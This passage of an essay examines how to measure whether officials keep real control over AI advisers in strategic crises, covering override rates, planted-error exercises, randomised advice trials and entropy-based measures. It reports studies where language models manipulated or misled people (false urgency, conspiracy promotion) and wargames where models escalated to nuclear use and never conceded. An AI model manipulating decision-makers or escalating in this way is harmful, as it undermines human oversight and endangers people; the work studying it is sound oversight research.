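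Overrides can also be frequent without measurably changing error rates. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the first randomised field trial of such a tool, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them about 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw none. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from the wider evidence that people are generally bad at judging when to override, and that American judges often override to detain people whom the algorithm would release.

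Incentives also affect override rates. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. The results fit the idea that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant reoffends. Officials who rarely override recommendations may therefore be following them to avoid blame rather than because they agree.

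A high override rate does not prove that people are in control. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which hospital clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of computer alerts about medication, depending on the study. Most researchers have concluded that the alerts are poor and that clinicians have stopped paying attention to them. *Learning from Disagreement* objects that each override also contains information about what an expert preferred and why. This is true, but someone has to examine the cases to extract it.

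The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline used a tool that scored the risk to each child from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which calls to investigate. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk cases, which the tool flagged as mandatory to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how staff responded when the fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases flagged as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when the tool had understated a risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest.

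De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably mattered that the staff could still see the original records and hear the call, and that they had learned to do the job before the tool arrived. A government could preserve its analysts' access to the original material, but the experience of working without the adviser will disappear as people retire, unless new analysts also practise without it. The result is also limited because a "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the working tool would have shown, and the working tool could also have been wrong about a child.

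### Planting errors on purpose

In Allegheny County, a fault gave staff some wrong advice, and researchers could later identify it and see how staff had treated it. A government can create the same conditions deliberately with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers place in an adviser's output during an exercise. In a rehearsal of the border crisis, for example, testers could change the adviser's summary to say that field hospitals are moving forward, while the original report in the file says they have not moved. The testers would then see whether anyone notices before the recommendation reaches the leader.

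Planting errors in the AI's advice is the most practical way to learn how often a staff rejects wrong advice on strategic questions, since nobody can tell which of the AI's real recommendations were wrong. The method works for errors of fact and reasoning. Testers can plant a false premise for mobilising, but they cannot plant a wrong answer on whether to mobilise, because they do not know the right one.

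Testers should record separately whether people found the error and whether they rejected the recommendation. An analyst may spot the false report about field hospitals and still favour mobilisation because of the fuel depots. The log will then contain no override, even though the analyst caught the error.

The exercise must also include sound recommendations; otherwise a staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Testers can be sure that the errors they planted are errors, but they have to rely on independent experts to judge whether the rest of the advice is sound, and those experts may be wrong.

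A handful of errors is too few to estimate a staff's detection rate reliably. If the staff catches four out of five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 28 to 99 per cent. With 16 out of 20, it runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. To include 20 errors while keeping them as rare as they would be with an adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time, a test needs 400 recommendations.

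Testers will want to save time by making errors more common, but this would probably make staff seem better at catching errors than they are. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people followed wrong advice more often when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officials who encounter an error in every fifth recommendation will be more alert than they would be after a year of accurate briefings. The result of such an exercise is best read as an upper limit on how often staff would catch errors in their normal work.

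The kind of error planted matters as much as the number. Staff who catch a misplaced decimal point may miss a forecast that rests on rail traffic the neighbour has staged. The adviser's own past mistakes are good ones to plant, because they resemble its next ones. Testers must tell everyone about the planted errors afterwards and remove them from the files, so that nobody acts on a false report in a real crisis.

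### What happens when the rate becomes a target

Suppose a regulator decides that a staff with real control should override at least 10 per cent of recommendations. The adviser is right 95 times out of 100, and the staff judges every recommendation correctly. After rejecting the five wrong recommendations, the staff still has to reject five right ones to meet the target, and its results fall from 100 right decisions to 95. If the developer then improves the adviser so that it is right 99 times out of 100, the staff has to reject nine right recommendations, so the target does more damage as the adviser improves.

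Officials would find easy ways to meet a minimum override rate. They could change only the date on a plan, or reject recommendations about minor matters and accept the ones about war. They could also ask the contractor to include some obviously weak proposals for them to reject. A maximum rate would be just as easy to meet, because officials could question the AI adviser until it recommended what they already wanted, and then accept the recommendation.

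Tests with seeded errors are harder to game than override rates, but not by much if careers depend on the result. Someone may leak the list of errors, or testers who want their department to pass may plant easy ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases known to be wrong, and ensuring that overrides don't harm their careers where managers measure output. An analyst who must clear 300 reports before a morning briefing loses time with every objection, whatever the official policy on dissent.

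Override rates miss some careful supervision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes people with diabetes who supervise an AI that recommends insulin doses. Besides accepting or overriding a dose, they can prick a finger to test their blood. If the test confirms the dose, they accept it, and the override count is the same as if they had never checked. The count also misses the work of an analyst who spends a morning reading the original reports and concludes that the AI adviser was right.

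The raw override rate is still worth collecting as a warning sign. If a staff that used to reject one recommendation in 20 has rejected none of the last 300, either the adviser has improved or people have stopped reading its recommendations. A reviewer can find out which by checking a sample of cases and planting some errors to see whether anyone catches them. The rate is only useful as a warning while nobody has a reason to keep it at a particular level.

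## Counterfactual influence as a measure of control

Counterfactual influence on a decision is the difference between what a leader decided with AI advice and what the same leader would have decided without it. It distinguishes two cases that the override log records identically. When a prime minister accepts a recommendation to mobilise, the AI adviser may have changed the prime minister's mind, or the prime minister might have mobilised anyway.

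Nobody can observe the difference the adviser's paper made to the prime minister's decision, because the prime minister cannot face the same crisis both with and without it. Across many decisions, however, researchers can compare people who received advice with similar people who did not. If chance determines who receives it, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and the difference in how often they choose to strike is an estimate of the advice's average influence.

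An average can hide a great deal. Suppose ten leaders face the same crisis:

| Number of leaders | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hold back | Strike |
| 3 | Strike | Hold back |
| 2 | Strike | Strike |
| 2 | Hold back | Hold back |

Suppose five of ten leaders would strike without advice and five of the same ten would strike with it. The average influence of the advice is zero, even if it changes six of the decisions, three toward striking and three away from it. A researcher who compared a group with advice to a group without it, and knew only that half of each struck, could not distinguish this case from one in which the advice changed no decisions or all of them. In general, if a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of the other strike, the share of decisions changed by the advice is at least the difference between *p* and *q*, and at most the smaller of *p* + *q*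 and 2 − *p* − *q*.

Researchers can narrow this range by splitting the results by what the adviser recommended. If the three leaders who switched to striking had received advice to strike, and the three who switched away from striking had received advice to hold back, the split results would show the two shifts separately.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists often measure influence by asking people for a judgement before and after they receive advice. The weight of advice is how far a person moves, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

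**weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)**

Suppose a leader first favours a response at level 2 on a ten-point escalation scale. The AI adviser recommends level 8, and the leader settles on 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the leader had stayed at 2, and 1 if the leader had moved to 8.

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half adopted it and the rest ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore counts how often people changed their answers as well as how far they moved. People responded more to AI advice than to human advice in three of its four tasks, but more to human advice in the fourth, which involved sarcasm.

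The fraction becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first judgement. If the leader starts at 2, receives advice of 3 and ends at 4, the weight is 2. If the advice is also 2, the weight is undefined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* dropped cases in which the advice was less than five units from the first judgement and limited the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. After these adjustments, its 69 participants gave similar weight to a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert. The differences were below 0.06 and could have been due to chance.

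Cutting the weights removes information that a government would want. A leader who starts at 4, receives advice of 8 and moves to 3 has a weight of −0.25. The advice may well have changed that decision, but the adjusted data would record the leader as having ignored it.

A choice between striking and not striking is binary, so the influence of advice on it can't be measured as a distance. For choices of this kind, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compares people's predictions before and after AI advice and records their confidence each time on a seven-point scale. Confidence matters because a leader can keep the same decision but become much more certain of it, and so less willing to reconsider when new reports arrive.

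For strategic decisions, the main weakness of the weight of advice is that the AI may already have influenced the first judgement. Suppose the prime minister would have chosen level 2 after reading the original reports, but chooses 7 after reading the AI adviser's summary of them. The adviser then recommends 8, and the prime minister stays at 7. The weight of advice is 0, although the AI has moved the prime minister by five levels. A government could ask an official who has seen none of the AI's material for a first judgement, but the official might have disagreed with the prime minister even without the AI's influence.

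Events other than the advice can also change the second judgement. If an ally telephones between the two judgements with news that more brigades are moving, the formula includes the effect of the call in the adviser's influence. To separate the two effects, researchers need a comparison group that gets the call but not the advice.

### Assigning advice at random

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that made this kind of comparison in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to require a cash deposit. The tool being tested uses age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and it recommends either a signature or cash. Court staff calculated the scores for every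 case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest in every case.

On average, the printout made almost no difference. The judge asked only for a signature from 705 of 943 people without it, and from 705 of 948 people with it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, including the ones the judge never saw. Their counts give the following rates:

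| The tool recommended | Judge required cash without seeing the recommendation | Judge required cash after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

As with the ten leaders, the recommendations moved decisions in both directions and the changes cancelled out. The judge's decisions matched 69.9 per cent of the hidden recommendations and 75.5 per cent of the visible ones. This rise of 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, implies that seeing the recommendation changed at least five or six decisions in every 100.

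The judge made the decision the tool recommended in most cases even when the recommendation was hidden, so the 75.5 per cent does not mean that the judge deferred to the tool in three cases out of four. *Man and machine* gives a figure of about 70 per cent for this trial, which is closer to the rate for the hidden recommendations.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges decided from files, without a hearing, so the researchers could see everything the judges saw. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in about 20 per cent of cases when they could not see the recommendation and 28 per cent when they could. When the tool recommended against such a release, showing judges the recommendation hardly changed the rate. Because the recommendations influenced judges mainly towards release,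 the overall rate of release without cash bail also rose, from about 18 to 24 per cent.

These trials measured the influence of a printout, not of all the information that computers supplied. A government could make a similar comparison by showing an AI adviser's recommendation to some teams and hiding it from others. But if every team had read the same AI-written summary, the comparison would miss the summary's influence. Measuring that would require some teams to work from the original reports.

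An adviser can also affect decisions when its advice is hidden, if people have learned what it usually recommends. Imai and colleagues assume that seeing the scores in one case does not change the judge's decision in another, and present supporting evidence from their data. The assumption would be harder to defend in the case of an official who has read the adviser's briefings every morning for a year.

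In a strategic crisis, the other side may have an AI adviser too. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) tested advice in two games between rival firms, with a comparison group that received none. In the first game, 107 participants set prices between 10 and 100 in groups of three, and only the lowest price earned anything. Advice to set a higher price worked at first but lost influence over ten rounds, probably because anyone who followed it was easy to undercut. Even then, participants avoided prices above the recommended one. In the second game, 129 participants chose how much to produce. Advice to produce less had a lasting effect and raised profits because rivals received similar advice.

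In the pricing game, people could learn from ten rounds of results, which a leader in a crisis cannot do. The production game suggests that a trial giving advice to only one government could misjudge the advice's influence when both governments use it. A real crisis happens only once, so governments could randomise advice on strategic decisions only in exercises such as wargames.

### How much the advice leaves undecided

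Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a measure that requires no comparison group. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from how uncertain an observer would be about the final decision. They then calculate how much of that uncertainty remains once the observer knows everything the automated system detected, concluded and recommended:

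**human share = H(decision, given the automated inputs) / H(decision)**

H is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 1 if both options are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The human share is 0 if the automated inputs completely determine the decision and 1 if the decision is independent of them.

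Suppose an AI adviser recommends striking in half of all cases and holding back in the rest, and a leader follows each kind of recommendation nine times in ten. An observer who has not seen the recommendation considers both decisions equally likely, so the entropy is 1. After seeing it, the observer expects the leader to follow it with a probability of 0.9. The remaining entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47, so the human share is 0.47. The leader's override rate is 10 per cent.

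| How often the leader follows the recommendation | Human share |
|---|---|
| 10 times in 10 | 0 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.47 |
| 7 times in 10 | 0.88 |
| 5 times in 10 | 1 |
| Never | 0 |

A leader who always does the opposite of what the adviser recommends has a share of 0, which makes sense because the adviser could control that leader by recommending the reverse of what it wanted. But a leader who tosses a coin has a share of 1, so a high share can reflect independence without judgement. The share also depends on how often the adviser makes each recommendation. If the adviser recommends striking only one time in ten, a leader who follows its advice nine times in ten has a share of 0.69 instead of 0.47.

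A more serious problem is that a leader who agrees for independent reasons can score the same as one who defers. Suppose one leader signs nine in ten recommendations without reading the reports behind them. Another studies the original reports and reaches a conclusion before seeing the adviser's recommendation, and the two agree nine times in ten. Both leaders have a human share of 0.47.

The Wisconsin trial shows roughly how large this error can be. Applying the formula to Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts gives a human share of 0.83 when the judge saw the recommendation and 0.91 when the judge did not. A recommendation the judge never saw had no influence, so the second figure should be 1. It is lower because the judge's decisions and the tool's recommendations were based on some of the same facts. These shared facts account for about half of the judge's apparent dependence on the tool,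 which nobody could tell without the comparison group. This supports Klonowska's objection that the human's influence on a decision cannot be separated from the machine's, at least when the only evidence is a record of recommendations and decisions.

Douer and Meyer used signal detection theory to calculate the human share for an ideally rational operator who had an automated targeting aid but always made the final decision. When the aid was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the share fell below 20 per cent. When it was more than three times as good, the share was usually close to zero. The share was higher if the operator and the aid's designers disagreed strongly about how serious different mistakes were, because a rational operator then relied less on the aid.

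The calculation assumes that the operator, the aid and the environment stay the same over many decisions. With an AI adviser, a model update or an unfamiliar crisis would break that assumption.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions in two laboratory experiments and found that they correlated strongly with what people did. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a very good aid. They relied on it too little, and so kept a larger share of the decision than was good for their results. A government that tried to maximise its leaders' share would encourage the same mistake. (The 2019 paper misprints one term in the expanded formula, which should be the entropy of the recommendation. The 2018 version prints it correctly.)

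### When influence is not a loss of control

Suppose the prime minister intends to mobilise. The AI adviser points out that the neighbour's field hospitals have not moved, an analyst confirms this from the original report, and the prime minister decides to wait. The advice is decisive, because without it the prime minister would have mobilised. But the prime minister understands the reason and could have rejected it, and so has better control over the decision than if they had mobilised without knowing about the hospitals.

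Influence does not show whether a decision improved. In Wisconsin, the recommendations changed some decisions without making decisions more accurate overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge.

Accurate advice can still omit what a decision depends on. In the Utah study, Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, but not what an intervention would change. Requiring cash bail might prevent a crime, provoke one or make no difference. Likewise, a prime minister told that there is a 70 per cent chance of attack if the government waits still does not know whether mobilising would deter the neighbour or provoke it. The figure is good evidence, but it is not enough on its own to justify mobilising.

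A government therefore needs to know both whether advice changed a leader's mind and how. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that a person can examine. Manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper counts manipulation as a harm in itself, even if it fails or leads to a good result. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly distinguishes giving people reasons they can inspect and reject from deceiving them.

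### How far AI moves opinions and choices

Current models can be more persuasive than professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with several groups of persuaders, including professional political canvassers, in more than 16,000 conversations about political issues. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the models moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and canvassers did. The models also got people to give more real money to charity.

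*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether a model could change people's attitudes and behaviour. The model tried to persuade 14,779 people to take actions such as signing real petitions or giving to charity. It had sizeable effects on behaviour, but these were not correlated with its effects on attitudes. A government that only asked its leaders whether an AI adviser had changed their views might therefore misjudge its effect on their decisions.

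In everyday use, the effects seem much smaller. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. Kalla gave some of them a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla argues that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. Tadepalli likewise finds no evidence that AI persuasion is having large effects outside experiments.

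This is less reassuring for strategic decisions, because a prime minister who asks an AI adviser whether to mobilise has chosen to have that conversation. But a prime minister has staff who can argue back, and the participants in these experiments did not, so the experiments are better evidence of how a model can influence one person alone with it than of how it would influence a cabinet.

### Telling reasons from manipulation

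One way to look for manipulation is to search the adviser's answers for manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer participants on public policy, investments or food supplements. Some versions were told to use techniques such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. Others had the same hidden goal but were told not to deceive.

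In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of answers contained at least one of these techniques when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had no such instructions. Yet the two versions were often about equally persuasive, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. Counting techniques may reveal that an adviser is trying to manipulate, but it does not measure how much influence the adviser has. It would also produce false alarms in a crisis, when an accurate warning may be frightening and the urgency may be real.

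Checking whether the adviser's claims are true is more promising. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and different instructions by up to 27 per cent. These methods worked by exploiting the models' ability to find and use information quickly, and an AI adviser with access to a government's files would have a lot of information to use. Where the methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate, so a government should not treat an adviser's persuasiveness as a sign that its reasons are good.

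People are also poor at noticing when an AI misleads them. In an experiment reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. People thought it gave stronger arguments and more new information when it argued for the conspiracy. So a prime minister's impression that an AI gave good reasons is weak evidence that it did.

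Instructing the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut its ability to promote conspiracies from 11.9 to 4.6 points and left it roughly as good at debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. But GPT-4o still increased belief in theories that were nearly all false, even though only 5.9 per cent of the claims it made for them were clearly false. A misleading case can consist mostly of true statements. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that seemingly neutral chatbots could shift people's preferences for the US budget by framing the issues around values such as fiscal conservatism, without explicit misinformation for fact-checkers to correct.

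Disclosure can catch some of what fact-checking misses. After the conversations that promoted conspiracies, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and another AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief in the conspiracies fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. An official could similarly tell the prime minister which reports the adviser left out and how it framed the choice, then ask whether the prime minister still wants to mobilise. If so, the decision is more likely to rest on good reasons. The official should work from the original reports, because a correction from a second AI may also persuade for the wrong reasons.

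A more direct test would vary the quality of the reasons and measure the influence each time. Organisers of an exercise could assign teams at random to receive no advice, a sound case for mobilising, or an equally polished case that rests on a false report. Two governments might get these results:

| Advice | Teams that mobilise, government A | Teams that mobilise, government B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
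| Sound case | 70% | 70% |
| Case based on a false report | 40% | 70% |

Sound advice raises the share of teams that mobilise by 40 percentage points in both governments. Unsound advice raises it by 10 points in government A and by 40 in government B. Government A's teams respond mainly to the evidence, while government B's respond to the recommendation or to how well the adviser argues for it. The difference between the two effects, 30 points for A and zero for B, is a better measure of control than either effect alone.

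To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as government A's, organisers would need about 42 teams in each of the two groups that receive advice. A government has only one cabinet, so they would have to use teams of staff. The test would also miss a bias in the adviser's priorities. If the adviser gave too much weight to holding the border province and too little to avoiding a wider war, both the sound case and the unsound one would contain that bias.

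## Whether control can be tested before a crisis

A government can find out whether its officials control an AI adviser only by testing them in exercises. Decades may pass between crises in which a country's leaders seriously consider war, and by the next one both the officials and the model will have changed. A government can hold exercises as often as it is willing to pay for them, but even a long run of good results is weaker evidence of control than it seems.

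### What a clean record can show

Suppose testers plant a false report in each exercise, and the staff fails if the report reaches the leader unchallenged. A staff that passes 30 exercises in a row could still have a true failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

If the exercises are independent and the staff fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* exercises is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

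**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Exercises without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Running 300 exercises at one a month would take 25 years. A single failure in 30 exercises raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15 per cent.

Thirty exercises also rarely provide as much information as 30 independent trials. If the same designers write them in six batches of five, and the results within each batch have a correlation of 0.5, they contain roughly as much information as ten independent exercises, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent. The count should start again when the developer updates the model or the experienced officials leave.

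Exercises are much better at finding faults than at proving there are none. If one exercise shows that nobody on the staff reads the medical reports, the government can fix that without knowing how often it would have mattered.

### When AI models play the leaders

AI models can play hundreds of crisis games in the time people need for one, so it is tempting to use them to get larger samples. In the best-known recent example, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out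 nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

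For a government testing an AI adviser, the effect of deadlines matters more than the 95 per cent figure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Staff who had tested it only in exercises without a deadline would have thought it cautious. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

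In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating such games as evidence about war between human leaders. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between language models provide data only on language models. Payne accepts much of this and describes the results as "machine psychology". Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

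League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the rules of the game instead. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran a game between two nuclear states with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. They say they cannot tell which difference between the two games mattered. To find out, they propose running one fixed model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

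Smaller changes can also affect a model's decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words, asking a small model to think about de-escalation before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent.

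Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model and ten runs of each version are weak support for that conclusion, and the study's score did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. If 50 words can make a model much calmer, a careless or hostile change to the instructions might make it more aggressive. A test result therefore applies only to an adviser with the same instructions and settings.

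More runs do not correct a model's bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Weighing the same steak a hundred times on that scale gives a precise but wrong answer. A thousand games would show accurately how one model tends to play, but not whether its play is sensible or whether a prime minister would follow its advice.

### When people play the leaders

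Games with human players show how people decide, although most have not tested AI advice. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three language models in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams advised an American president on how to respond to Chinese militia boats crowding an aircraft carrier group, and on when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second half, they learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired and killed militia members.

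The models played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team's discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine. The models were in some respects more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon, and their simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. These models are old, but the result is a warning against using a simulated cabinet to predict how a real one would treat advice.

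Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and found no significant effect on the teams' choices. This is only a small piece of evidence about trust in AI. If the 48 teams were split evenly between the two descriptions, the game had a good chance of detecting only effects of around 40 percentage points or more on any one action.

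CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* has the same weakness to a greater degree. The Washington think tank ran two crisis games in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. It randomly chose which players would know how advanced their rival's AI was. The two groups' strategies did not differ significantly, and CSIS presents this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with about 15 people in each group, the games were likely to detect only a difference of about 50 percentage points or more. The players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so their choices were not independent. In any case, CSIS varied what players knew about their rival's AI, not whether they had AI advice themselves.

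The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which defence attachés from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis. The organisers wanted to know whether the AI could imitate a state convincingly, and did not set out to evaluate the attachés' decisions.

### When AI advises the people who decide

No published study appears to have randomly assigned teams of experienced officials to receive AI advice in a simulated strategic crisis. The experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli military personnel resembled such a study in some respects, but they concerned identifying aircraft and approving targets. Rautenbach argues in *Play to prevent* that wargames should examine automation bias in nuclear decisions.

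*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, begins to test human control with an experiment in which 113 people made decisions for the United States in five imaginary crises with North Korea. In each crisis, they had 25 warning indicators and one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated these assessments.

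After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake in the first four | 9.1% |

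These percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. With groups this small, the reliable AI's true effect could be from about 5 to 41 percentage points. Still, this is direct evidence of automation bias in a decision about nuclear war, made when participants had the contrary evidence in front of them.

The thesis is weaker evidence about governments, because its participants decided alone and 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same warning from a human analyst, so participants may have been following confident advice in general rather than AI in particular.

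The results from the group that had seen the AI fail are the most relevant to training. Tao concludes that a simulated failure can protect people against automation bias. But in both the earlier failure and the final test, the AI mistakenly raised an alarm that was far out of line with the indicators. The final test also included no case in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading. Participants who had seen the failure may have learned to ignore the AI, which would protect them against a false alarm but also make them more likely to dismiss a real one.

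### What officers say they would trust

Surveys can reach senior officers who have no time for a long exercise. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train people who may become generals and admirals. Each officer rated nine versions of a military AI technology that differed at random in features such as precision, autonomy, regulation and civilian casualties.

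The officers rated their trust on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Their average rating was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Systems that shared control with humans scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

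Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The results show only that officers do not say they would defer, which is weaker evidence, because the survey gave them no advice to follow or reject. An officer who sincerely distrusts AI may still accept its forecast when tired and an hour from a deadline. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

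The survey is also less strategic than its title suggests, because its scenarios do not include an AI that advises a president on whether to start a war. The officers read about a large war in which the army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" on the ground, in the air or in space, for purposes such as strikes or intelligence collection.

### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would combine the experienced players of the wargames with the random advice of Tao's thesis. Teams of five officials, one of them acting as leader, would handle the same build-up on a border. At random, a team would receive no AI advice, a sound recommendation to mobilise, or an equally polished one that rests on a planted false report. A trial could run like this:

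1. For two weeks, the teams that will receive advice get a short daily briefing from the adviser. All of these briefings are accurate, so the officials get used to relying on it.
2. On the day of the exercise, every team reads a selection of original reports. In half of the teams, each member privately writes down a first judgement.
3. The teams assigned to receive advice get the adviser's paper. They may question the adviser, ask for other options or send an analyst back to the files.
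4. The leader decides and writes down the reasons.
5. An hour later, a message reports that the brigades are going home, and observers see whether the decision changes.
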